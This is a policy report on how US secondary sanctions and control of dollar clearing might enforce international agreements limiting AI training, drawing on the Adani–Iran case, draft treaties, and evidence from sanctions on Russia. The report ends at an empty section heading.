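# Secondary sanctions and dollar leverage against violators of AI agreements

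## How dollar payments work and why they give the United States leverage

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, payments or investment that a state imposes to punish another state or change its conduct. Most sanctions bind only the citizens, companies and banks of the state that imposes them. Secondary sanctions penalise foreigners for dealing with the target, even when the dealings have no link to the sanctioning state. The United States uses them far more than any other state, and the penalty foreign banks fear most is losing the ability to make dollar payments.

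Whether that power could help enforce an international agreement on artificial intelligence is an open question. Such an agreement might, for example, cap the computing power used to train an AI model, and its members would need a way to respond to a state that broke the cap or sheltered a company that did. As of early December 2026, no binding AI agreement has sanctions attached, so the evidence comes from sanctions on other targets, above all Iran.

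### A payment from India to Dubai

In November 2023 Adani Enterprises, the flagship company of an Indian conglomerate, paid $5,672,024 for a shipload of propane from a trading company in Dubai. The shipping papers listed the cargo's origin as Oman, but the gas was Iranian. In May 2026 Adani agreed to pay $275 million to settle with the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that runs most US sanctions, over this and a string of similar purchases. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* describes the trade in detail but does not name the banks, so the route below is the standard one for such a payment.

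1. Adani tells its bank in India to pay the Dubai company, and the bank takes the money from Adani's account.
2. The Indian bank cannot settle dollars itself. It keeps a dollar account at a large bank in New York, here Bank A. An account that one bank holds at another for this purpose is a correspondent account. The Dubai company's bank has one too, at Bank B, also in New York.
3. The Indian bank sends Bank A a message over SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks. The message tells Bank A to take $5,672,024 from the Indian bank's account and pay it to Bank B for the Dubai bank.
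4. Bank A deducts the sum and pays Bank B through one of two US settlement systems, CHIPS or Fedwire.
5. Bank B adds the sum to the Dubai bank's account and sends a message to confirm it. The Dubai bank then credits the trading company.

Two New York banks change their books and two foreign banks change theirs to match, but no dollars travel to India or Dubai. If both foreign banks use the same New York bank, the fourth step is only an entry in that bank's own ledger, and the payment still takes place in the United States.

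### The message and the money

SWIFT, a cooperative of financial institutions with headquarters near Brussels, carries payment instructions but does not move money. *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, explains that European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973, partly because they worried about depending on a rival system that First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was developing. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. A bank that loses SWIFT can in principle still send instructions some other way, slowly and at some risk of error. Losing its last New York correspondent is more serious, because the bank then has nobody to instruct.

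Settlement, or clearing, is the step that ends the debt between Bank A and Bank B. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs a settlement system called Fedwire. Only banks and certain other financial institutions with an account at a Federal Reserve Bank may take part, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Fedwire Funds Services* page. The Reserve Bank debits the sender's account and credits the receiver's, one payment at a time, and neither side can reverse the transfer. In July 2025 Federal Reserve Financial Services put the average daily value of transfers at more than $4.7 trillion. The average payment in 2024 was $5.4 million but the median was only about $18,000, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Action To Expand Fedwire Funds Service and National Settlement Service* (2025), so the system carries many modest commercial transfers and a few enormous ones.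 Membership figures are harder to find, but about 7,300 participants sent transfers in 2008, and bank mergers have probably lowered that number since.

CHIPS, the Clearing House Interbank Payments System, is the private alternative and has far fewer participants. The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026) list 42. In 2025 they exchanged an average of $2.01 trillion a day in about 632,000 payments, and the daily average rose to $2.21 trillion over the first 83 business days of 2026. CHIPS continuously matches offsetting payments, which lets banks settle with less cash. If Bank A owes Bank B $100 million and Bank B owes Bank A $90 million, Bank A only has to pay the $10 million difference. PYMNTS's *CHIPS Payment System Gained 9% in Average Daily Value in 2025* reports The Clearing House's estimate that this saved an average of $15.4 million a day. In 2011 CHIPS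 had 52 participants and carried about 379,000 payments a day, so the number of payments has grown by two-thirds while the number of participants has fallen.

Fedwire is open 22 hours a day, five days a week, and the Federal Reserve plans to add a sixth day in 2028 or 2029. The Federal Reserve Board says the change is meant partly to support the dollar's role in world commerce. Some firms it consulted pointed to Middle Eastern markets that work from Sunday to Thursday, and to other countries that are extending their own payment systems' hours.

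### Where US law applies

Adani is Indian, its supplier was in Dubai, and the gas went from Iran to India, but US law applied because Bank A and Bank B handled the payment. The legal guide Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) explains that US sanctions apply primarily to "US persons", which include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the country. New York banks and the New York branches of foreign banks are US persons, so they may not process payments for Iranian gas. A foreigner who leads them to do so is liable for "causing" the violation.

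OFAC used this reasoning in its case against Adani. It counted 32 dollar payments, worth a total of $192,104,044, that US institutions had processed for Iranian cargoes. Chalos & Co's *OFAC Settles Iranian-LPG Enforcement for $275 Million*, a law firm's note on the case, gives the maximum penalty as $384,208,088, twice the value of the payments. OFAC did not need to show that Adani knew where the gas came from, and none of the documents the company received pointed explicitly to Iran. OFAC faulted Adani for ignoring many warning signs. This was a primary sanction, regardless of the company's nationality, because primary sanctions cover transactions that pass through a state's territory as well as the state's own people.

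If Adani paid in dirhams, the currency of the United Arab Emirates, the Indian bank would need a correspondent in the Emirates instead of New York, and no US person would handle the money. In the actual case, Adani bought 35 cargoes of Iranian gas from the supplier and its affiliates, but OFAC listed only 32 apparent violations. For the other three, Adani either never completed the payment or paid entirely in dirhams.

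Secondary sanctions are meant for cases like the payment in dirhams. OFAC defines them as a tool that explicitly targets non-US persons, such as foreign banks, for certain transactions with people on its blacklist or for other specified activities. *OFAC Issues New FAQs Clarifying Iran Secondary Sanctions*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that breaches of primary sanctions carry fines, whereas secondary sanctions threaten the foreigner with being sanctioned too. Washington can blacklist a company or bar a bank from holding correspondent accounts in New York. In March 2023, for example, OFAC blacklisted an affiliate of Adani's Dubai supplier for buying gas from a blacklisted Iranian company to resell. The stated ground was the purchase itself, regardless of the currency used.

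Fadavi Ardekani (2020), writing from inside the French bank BNP Paribas, notes that these terms have no generally agreed definition, although most practitioners draw the line at the link to the United States. Secondary sanctions can apply without an American link, but they hurt only those who have one or want one. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Overview of US sanctions laws and regulations* describes the mechanism as restricting access to US markets, and a trader with no dollar business and no American customers has little to lose from that. The Dubai bank has much more to lose because it needs Bank B for every dollar payment its customers make or receive, so a threat over one client's gas puts all of that business at risk.

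Banks therefore police their own customers. In February 2024 a Dubai bank stopped a payment for one of Adani's cargoes and asked whether the gas came from Iraq or Iran. It let the money through after the supplier provided more shipping documents, which OFAC believes were forged.

### Why there is a hub to control

Nobody designed the dollar system as a weapon, and it isn't obvious why world payments should run through a few dozen institutions in one country. Farrell and Newman developed their theory of "weaponized interdependence" to explain how such concentration arises and when a state can exploit it.

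Farrell and Newman borrow from the study of networks, which describes any system as nodes (here banks) and the ties between them (here accounts). In many real networks, nodes differ greatly in their number of ties, or degree, partly because newcomers prefer to join nodes that already have many. In the simplest mathematical version, the chance that a newcomer picks a given node is proportional to that node's degree, so a bank with 30 correspondents is three times as likely to get the next one as a bank with 10. A bank in Nairobi that wants a dollar account does best to open it at a New York bank where its trading partners' banks already hold theirs, because payments between them then need only a ledger entry. Farrell and Newman give two other causes of this inequality. A service becomes more valuable as more people use it, and central institutions learn more from their traffic and so become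 better partners.

Once hubs exist, anyone who leaves on their own is at a disadvantage. A challenger has to offer a better system and also persuade many users to move together. Alternatives such as CIPS, China's system for payments in its own currency, face this difficulty. Farrell and Newman claim only that hubs resist change in the short to medium term, and they accept that networks may shift over a longer period.

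A state that controls a hub gains two powers. The first is the ability to see what flows through the hub, called the "panopticon effect" after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard can watch every cell. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records and searched them for terrorist money. SWIFT had refused a similar request from an international anti-money-laundering body in 1992, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone operator. The Treasury was harder to refuse, partly because SWIFT kept a duplicate data centre in Virginia.

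However, US institutions can see a payment without recognizing what is behind it. Adani's 32 payments passed through US institutions over about a year and a half. In each, an Indian importer paid a Dubai trader, and neither was on a blacklist. The signs that the gas came from Iran lay elsewhere, in a suspiciously low price, in ships that switched off their tracking signals, and in a certificate for fully refrigerated gas from an Omani port that had no equipment to load it. Adani stopped buying in June 2025, after public reports of the trade. If a front company paid for AI chips or rented computing time on a violator's behalf, its payments would look just as ordinary.

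The second power, the "chokepoint effect", is the state's ability to cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it. Farrell and Newman separate this from the older idea of market power, in which a large country closes its own market to a target. The target can then turn to other markets, whereas losing access to the hub also removes much of its ability to deal with third countries.

### Two conditions, and the growth of the tool

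The theory requires that a state have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it. On the internet, the United States fully met only the first condition. Most of the large internet companies are American, and US agencies could compel them to hand over data. But Washington had committed itself to keeping online business largely free of government control, and it had no institutions for cutting other states off from the network. The European Union has jurisdiction over SWIFT, which sits on its territory, but its decision-making is too fragmented for it to use the hub readily without American pressure.

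Dollar clearing meets both conditions, and the United States needs no other government's consent to use it. Excluding Iranian banks from SWIFT in 2012, by contrast, took European law as well as American threats. OFAC, which enforces US sanctions, can impose civil penalties on people who had no reason to know they were breaking the rules. Chambers counts 47 OFAC enforcement actions since June 2023, with settlements and penalties of over $2.1 billion.

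Farrell and Newman call their own test of the theory a plausibility probe. It examines financial messaging and the internet in depth, but dollar clearing, the hub that matters most for secondary sanctions, appears mainly in a footnote as an area where anecdotal evidence suggests a similar process. The theory seems to fit dollar clearing well, but applying it there goes beyond their evidence. The political scientist Daniel Drezner accepts the core idea but warns against stretching it. His introduction to *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* notes that Russia's use of its gas pipelines against its neighbours brought uneven results at best, and that China's withholding of rare-earth exports from Japan in 2010 weakened its leverage in the long run. Controlling a large share of a good's supply is not enough to give a country leverage if buyers can find another supplier.

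Drezner traces the American use of financial sanctions to work against money laundering in the late 1990s, when Treasury officials resisted such sanctions because they expected them to backfire. After the attacks of 2001, the United States created new institutions and began searching SWIFT's records. Officials were then surprised by how much damage they could do by cutting targets off from the dollar, and they moved from tracking terrorists' money to isolating whole banking systems. By August 2026 OFAC was running more than three dozen sanctions programmes, with a recent emphasis on companies in third countries.

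Drezner suspects that foreign banks and governments joined these networks more readily because the United States had not yet used them for coercion, and perhaps had not realised that it could. An AI agreement would have to rely on the same networks after everyone has seen them used that way.

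## Deciding what sanctions must do about a broken AI agreement

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has accepted a limit on what AI it may build, and none of their agreements provides for sanctions. Anyone planning sanctions for a broken AI agreement therefore has to work from draft treaties written by researchers outside government.

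### Where agreements stand

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel in the talks before the summit, so the official whose department runs OFAC also has a large part in AI diplomacy with China. On November 10 Bessent said the two governments would also use the dialogue to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that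 neither side had said publicly who would respond to alerts or what an alert would lead to.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen pointed out that neither government had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

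None of this defines a violation that sanctions could punish. The September agreement commits the two sides only to talk, and the November statement sets no standard that an outsider could check.

Proposals with real penalties go back at least to 2023, when Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an international body that would certify states, rather than companies, for how well they oversee civilian AI. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified states and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. Later drafts are much stricter and explicitly include sanctions.

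### The MIRI draft

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if it is built with present methods, published a full treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Several models on the market in 2025 had already been trained with more. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in an inspected facility.

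Article XI covers disputes. A member that suspects another of cheating notifies both the suspect and the treaty's Executive Council. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council for help, including a surprise inspection, and the host must then let inspectors in within 24 hours. So if the council waits for the explanation, inspectors could reach the site after about six days at the earliest, plus the council's deliberation time, which the article doesn't limit.

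Once the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, "call for sanctions", or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. The phrase "call for" is weak because the council cannot close bank accounts itself and Article XI does not oblige members to answer the call. OFAC or its foreign equivalents would still have to act under their own laws. Article I helps a little, because it requires members to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against outsiders. A member that ordered its banks to ignore sanctions on an outsider would arguably be in breach.

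The voting rules matter more. In MIRI's *Summary*, the council would at first consist of the United States and China and act by unanimous consensus, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold seats but have no veto, and most decisions need only a majority. China or the United States could therefore lose a vote on its own conduct, which is a good reason to doubt that either would join.

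Article XII of the draft treaty covers Protective Actions, which are cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them on credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members must first try milder measures, which the draft lists as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Sanctions that fail therefore still help to justify force.

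Members promise not to retaliate against each other's Protective Actions, but the article treats sanctions as a step before those actions. Read literally, it gives a state that cuts off a violator's banks less protection from reprisals than a state that bombs the violator's data centre. This may just be loose drafting, since MIRI's summary groups sanctions with the other actions. The draft also requires a state that uses force to publish its targets and the conditions for stopping, but it has no such rule for sanctions. It should have one, because a violator has little reason to comply if it doesn't know what would end the penalty.

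### A coalition without the superpowers

Another proposal starts with middle powers, states that cannot win an AI race but trade enough to have influence. It would take effect once its members made up at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them.

The penalties would rise as an outsider pursued more dangerous AI research beyond the reach of inspectors. They would start with tighter export controls, followed by targeted sanctions on people or companies, broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would define red lines for AI research and attach a fixed response to each. All members would act together when an outsider crossed a line, which would make the response predictable and spread any retaliation among them. In extreme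 cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

The outsider might well be the United States. The coalition could then close its own markets but would not control dollar clearing, and Washington could threaten the coalition's banks. The proposal also concedes that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach.

Few writers on enforcing AI agreements have worked out what banks would do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposals but does not cover penalties. Only two of the eight proposals use financial intelligence, both to track new chips.

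### How much time a violator needs

Sanctions have to work before the violator reaches a dangerous capability. Scher and colleagues give rough figures for how quickly others would catch up with a pause:

- If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would draw level in about six months.
- If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need "a couple of years".
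- If the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories behind them, a new project might need a decade or more.

The first two figures measure the time needed to reach the frontier as it stood when the pause began. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer superintelligence would take. The six-month figure has held up fairly well. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the Chinese lag at around seven months.

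Finke recommends that states give only four months' notice before leaving such an agreement. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so a longer period could trap members in the agreement while an outsider overtook them. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. These terms affect who counts as a violator. Under Finke's rule, a state that gave notice and resumed training four months later would not have violated the agreement, so the agreement would give no basis for sanctions. Under the MIRI draft, a state that left but kept those clusters would be an obvious target for sanctions.

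A single forbidden training run can be much quicker. The MIRI treaty text rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 limit in about 56 hours, less than the five days a suspect has to explain itself, so the violation may be over before the council meets. Sixteen H100s would take four years. One run just over the limit would not produce superintelligence, so the months or years above are still the better guide for a sanctions planner.

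The time available to respond also runs from when the cheating starts, which may be long before anyone notices. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres with at least about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it located held only 15% of the total. Its search covered only large sites, and governments could do better. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, so violators will need fewer chips and will be harder to detect.

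A planner might have between a few months and two years. The UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme were in place for years before the 2015 deal.

### Three aims

Governments can sanction a violator to deny it inputs, to raise its costs until it gives up, or to deter others from breaking the agreement too. Planners should choose an aim before a target, because each aim needs a different design and test of success.

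Denial means keeping the violator from getting chips, chipmaking equipment, rented computing time and the money to buy them. It succeeds if the violator ends up with less computing power, even if its leaders don't change their minds about the agreement, which makes it the best fit for a short deadline. Secondary sanctions can help by deterring the banks and suppliers that would otherwise handle the orders. They cannot switch off chips that are already running, so denial depends heavily on acting early.

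People usually think of sanctions as a way to raise the cost of a violation. The violator loses trade, investment and access to its money until its leaders decide that its AI project isn't worth it. This works only if they value what they are losing more than what they hope to gain, and leaders who expect superintelligence to give them a permanent advantage may accept almost any temporary loss.

Deterrence targets states and companies that have not cheated yet. They have to know the penalty in advance and believe it will be imposed, which is why the middle-power proposal sets fixed red lines. It is hard to tell whether deterrence has worked, because the only evidence is that nothing happened. Governments often punish one offender partly to warn the next, but with AI that warning comes too late if the first violator succeeds in building superintelligence.

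### Four kinds of violator

The chances of success depend at least as much on who the violator is. The ratings below are judgements based on the drafts and on how dollar payments work. No past case tests them directly.

| Violator | Denying it inputs | Raising its costs | Deterring others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Plausible if it buys or rents chips abroad | Plausible if it needs dollar banking or foreign customers | Plausible, since its rivals have the same weaknesses |
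| A small state hosting data centres | Most plausible, if sanctions arrive before the chips | Plausible, mainly through foreign owners and lenders | Plausible |
| A middle power | Partial: growth slows but installed chips keep running | Uncertain in the time available | Plausible if the penalties are known in advance |
| A great power | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful for its peers, better for third parties that might help it |

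When a company breaks the agreement, the outcome depends mostly on how its home government responds. A government that takes the agreement seriously can shut the company down under its own law, faster than any foreign sanction could. Sanctions matter when the government protects the company, and they are then really aimed at the state.

A small host state is the easiest case for sanctions. Its data centre probably contains imported chips, belongs to a foreign company and runs on borrowed money. The chip supplier, the owner and the lender are each likely to need dollars, as did the bank in Dubai that stopped to question Adani's payment. The main risk is that the owner moves the work to another small state.

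A middle power can hold out longer against sanctions because it has its own banks and industry. But it is also likely to start further behind, so the estimate of a couple of years applies, which gives sanctions the most time to work.

Finke assumes that only minor material factors would hold great powers to an agreement and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Even this motive depends on states with advanced AI still having something to gain from trade with the rest, which he calls uncertain. By contrast, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence endangers every participant, so fear of conflict might be enough to enforce an agreement once leaders understood the danger. That may be true of leaders who accept this view, but a government that breaks the agreement has probably either rejected the view or concluded that its rivals are cheating.

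China would also know when it negotiated that only the United States could impose the treaty's strongest financial penalty, and that the penalty could never be used against the United States. No other member would have a comparable tool if the United States broke the agreement. If China broke it, secondary sanctions might stop some foreign banks from financing its chip purchases, even if they did not change the Chinese government's behavior.

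## Estimating whether foreign banks and suppliers would comply

Secondary sanctions work only if the foreign banks and suppliers that deal with the violator would rather give up that business than risk losing access to dollars. A planner can estimate this for each one before making a threat, though some of the numbers will be guesses.

### The third party's choice

Suppose a bank earns a profit π from serving the violator. If it carries on, there is a chance p that it loses dollar access, which is worth L to it. If it drops the violator, there is a chance q that its own government punishes it for obeying a foreign sanction, at a cost of F. The bank cuts ties if

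p × L > π + q × F

Suppose a bank has π = $20 million and L = $400 million, and its country doesn't punish compliance. It drops the violator once p passes 5% ($20 million divided by $400 million). If its government instead threatens a $200 million fine for complying, and the bank sees a 20% chance of paying it, the expected fine is $40 million and the threshold rises to 15%. Blocking rules such as China's are meant to increase this expected penalty for complying.

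In practice, p is the chance that the US government discovers the dealings multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If these are 30% and 20%, p is 6%, which is barely enough to make the bank in the first example comply and far too low in the other. The formula also assumes that the bank is indifferent to risk. Managers who think losing access to dollars would ruin the bank will comply at a lower p than the formula implies.

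Threats cannot make a bank comply if it has almost no dollar business. If L is $10 million and π is still $20 million, p would have to exceed 200%, which is impossible. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a state can influence firms over which it has little direct power by pressing their government. This may be the only way to get a small local bank to comply.

Cutting off a very large bank would disrupt payments for thousands of companies, some of them American, and could spread losses to other banks. The bank may reasonably conclude that Washington is unlikely to do so, so p, the probability it assigns to being cut off, is low. But L, the loss it would suffer, is very large. A bank that would lose $20 billion if cut off and makes $100 million of profit from the violator should comply once p passes 0.5%.

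Events in China in 2024 fit this arithmetic. The larger Chinese banks stopped accepting yuan payments from Russian companies in April, after the United States threatened foreign banks over Russian military trade. According to GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership*, Russian businesses began making arrangements with smaller Chinese institutions the next month. Those institutions probably had much less dollar business to lose.

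For a supplier of chips or data-centre equipment, L can include American customers, parts and software as well as bank accounts. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) explain in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that a state is more powerful when it can threaten several relationships at once. But on the other side of the inequality, a chipmaker may earn far more from a violator than a bank earns from handling the payment.

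The violator can also raise π by offering better terms, and the sanctioning states can outbid it. Morgan and Xia (2026), in *Bystander on the Fence*, model this contest for a third country's support and apply it to Russian crude oil. Their model fits the observed data best if India, China and Russia were cooperating. They estimate that the sanctions could have been roughly 70% more effective if India and China had acted alone, or if the sanctioning coalition had made them a better offer. The model concerns tariffs on oil, so the figure does not carry over to banks or chips. Still, a planner should estimate how much it would cost to pay a third party to stop dealing with the violator, as well as what threat would make it stop.

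### What losing correspondents means

To estimate L, a planner needs to know how well a bank could make payments without its current correspondents. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) examines this by combining American, European and British sanctions lists from 2021 onward with commercial data on which banks hold accounts at which others, and in which currency.

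They measured a bank's importance with PageRank. A bank's PageRank is the share of time a traveller would spend there if they moved at random from bank to bank along correspondent ties. A tie to a well-connected bank therefore raises the score more than a tie to an obscure one. The scores in each currency's network add up to 100%.

| | Dollar | Euro | Yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks in emerging and developing economies with a correspondent in the currency | 90% | 88% | 34% |
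| Average number of steps between connected banks in different countries | About 3 | About 3 | Close to 4 |
| Share of total PageRank held by the top 10 banks | 77% | 51% | 52% |

The first row covers only banks that list correspondents. Chains of dollar or euro correspondents connect four to five times as many pairs of banks in different countries as yuan chains do, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study. The euro reaches almost as many banks as the dollar, but the dollar network is more concentrated, so pressure on ten banks affects most of it.

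Sanctions cut the share of targeted banks with a dollar correspondent from 87% to 28%, and the share with a euro correspondent from 85% to 22%. Banks that kept dollar access usually needed about a third more steps to reach banks in their main trading partners. Each extra step adds cost, delay and the risk that an intermediary fails.

Banks under American sanctions lost dollar correspondents in Europe and Asia as well as in New York. The losses abroad are only partial evidence that third parties complied with American sanctions, because the European Union and Britain often sanctioned the same banks, and some correspondents were obeying their own law. The loss of yuan correspondents is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that some correspondents also cut ties out of fear of the United States.

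Unsanctioned banks in Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar also lost Western correspondents. Bankers call it de-risking when a correspondent drops a whole class of customers because checking each one costs too much or because it expects more sanctions. Matvos and Neiman compared sanctioned banks with unsanctioned ones in the same country. Since the unsanctioned banks were also losing correspondents, the gap between the two groups probably understates the total damage. De-risking makes the threat of sanctions stronger but less precise. The unsanctioned banks turned partly to the yuan, and by 2025 the shortest payment route from Belarusian banks to about 20% of foreign institutions was in yuan, a larger share than for the dollar.

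### Why power falls faster than market share

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) presents the most developed economic model of this kind of leverage. In the model, a dominant state, the hegemon, supplies financial services to the world, and other countries have their own alternatives that work less well because fewer people use them. The hegemon threatens to withdraw its services from any foreign firm that refuses its demands.

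A firm complies if doing so costs it less than losing access to the hegemon's services. The hegemon's power over the firm is the firm's profit with those services minus its profit using the best available substitutes. This difference corresponds to L in the bank's decision. The model has no p because the hegemon always carries out its threat.

Governments in the model anticipate the threat and can subsidise their own alternatives. In the simplest version, every other country cuts itself off from the hegemon completely and ends up worse off than it would be without a hegemon. The hegemon therefore gains by credibly promising to demand less.

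The size of the gap depends on the share s of foreign supply that the hegemon controls, and on how easily buyers can replace one supplier with another. Economists measure the latter with the elasticity of substitution, σ, where a higher number means easier replacement. In the standard case, where σ stays constant, exclusion multiplies the price of the foreign services by

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

With σ = 2, the price rises tenfold if the hegemon controls 90% of supply, fivefold at 80% and twofold at 50%. Clayton and colleagues derive the same expression but set σ at 1.78 for finance, so the price rises faster as the hegemon's share grows. They also note that the expression covers only foreign services. A country's total loss depends on how much it spends on finance, how much of that spending goes abroad, and how well domestic banks can replace foreign ones. The last column below shows the results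 of the full formula using their average figures for 2019.

| Share controlled | Price multiple, σ = 2 | Price multiple, σ = 1.78 | Loss of profits in an average country (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 370 | 26.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 19 | 11.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

Log points are close to percentages when the numbers are small. The losses are shares of firms' profits, which make up about a fifth of national income in the model, so the effect on a whole economy is much smaller.

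In the full formula, power still falls fastest as control first drops from near 100%, as Clayton and colleagues say, but the fall is less sharp than in the price multiples. A fall in control from 99% to 90% removes more than half of the power, and a fall from 90% to 80% removes a third of what is left. A rival payment system could therefore seriously weaken American leverage while the dollar remained dominant by any ordinary measure.

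The estimates for particular countries vary widely. If the United States and its allies withdrew financial services together, profits would fall by 26.6 log points in the United Arab Emirates, 13.6 in Singapore, 1.9 in Russia, 1.0 in India and 0.6 in China. If the United States acted alone, they would fall by 4.6 in the Emirates and 0.2 in China. These figures support the view that small financial centres are good targets and great powers poor ones. They also show that much of the leverage comes from allies.

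I would not read them as a forecast for an AI dispute, however.

These estimates are for the medium run, when firms have had time to find substitutes, so losses in the first few months would probably be larger. They also group payments with insurance and asset management, which may hide how concentrated payments are.

Russia is the main worked example. After the sanctions of 2014, it built its own messaging system and bought fewer financial services from the West. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the American coalition's share of Russia's foreign financial services fell from about 93% before 2014 to 84% later, and that the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved. By their formula, the falling share alone would have cut that power by about a third, and the rest of the drop comes from Russia spending less on foreign finance. The data are poor, and one of their alternative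 series shows almost no decline. They call the evidence inconclusive in an appendix, but present the loss of power as a fact in their article for general readers.

### How banks have responded

The 2014 sanctions on Russia also show how banks behave when they fear harsher sanctions. The measures adopted that year restricted new lending to a few large Russian firms and left banks free to lend to nearly all the others. *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit* (Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry, 2025) compares banks whose parent companies were in sanctioning countries with banks whose parents were elsewhere. It uses confidential records of all cross-border lending by banks in Britain, including the British branches and subsidiaries of foreign banks.

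Garofalo and colleagues found that banks from sanctioning countries cut their claims on Russia by about 50% relative to banks from other countries. Both groups moved out of dollars, and their claims in other currencies grew by a factor of roughly 2.4 to 4 relative to their dollar claims. Among loans to the same Russian borrower, dollar loans cost about 0.55 percentage points more than similar euro loans, or about $550,000 a year on a $100 million loan.

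Many banks therefore kept the customer but switched to another currency, an option the simple formula omits. Switching lowers p while preserving most of π. Secondary sanctions can in principle remove this option, but the United States then has to discover payments that never pass through New York.

The loan data also imply that lenders could replace dollars with euros fairly easily, with an elasticity of about 3 to 5. Clayton and colleagues find that American financial power would fade quickly if the elasticity for finance were 3 or more. Their elasticity measures substitution between countries supplying a service, not between loan currencies, but the two results together suggest that the United States needs European cooperation more than the dollar's reach alone would imply.

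Targets also adapt to sanctions. *Crime and Punishment* (Mamonov, Pestova and Ongena, 2023) studies Russian banks that were sanctioned at different times between 2014 and 2019. It uses staggered difference-in-differences, which compares changes at banks already sanctioned with changes at banks not yet sanctioned, and it allows for banks preparing in advance. The early warning needed for deterrence therefore also gives a violator's banks time to prepare.

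The closest test of secondary sanctions themselves began in December 2023, when President Biden issued an order under which foreign banks could lose their correspondent accounts in the United States for serving Russia's military suppliers (National Law Review, *New Russia Sanctions Intensify Pressure on Banks Worldwide*, 2023). Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) explained that the order covered even unknowing dealings. This gave banks a reason to refuse innocent Russian customers as well.

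Turkish exports to Russia fell in the following months, and Russian imports from some countries dropped by a third, according to the blogger jpkoning (2024). But Russia's total imports fell by only 8% in the first eight months of 2024, according to bne IntelliNews' *US financial sanctions on Russia are working*, as traders found intermediaries and registered subsidiaries in third countries. China's trade with Russia fell sharply at first and began to recover in the second half of the year. None of these figures separates the effect of the threat from other changes in Russia's trade. A disruption of several months could matter a great deal to a violator still waiting for its chips, but an 8% cut in deliveries would hardly slow it down.

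## Choosing the legal instrument

The US government can pressure a foreign bank with anything from a letter to a criminal case. A planner who has only months will often choose based on speed, but some of the fast options are very hard to undo.

Most of these tools depend on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. It lets the president declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad, then freeze foreigners' property and forbid dealings with them. The president does this through an executive order that sets out what conduct can be sanctioned, and OFAC then chooses whom to sanction.

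### Letters and limits on accounts

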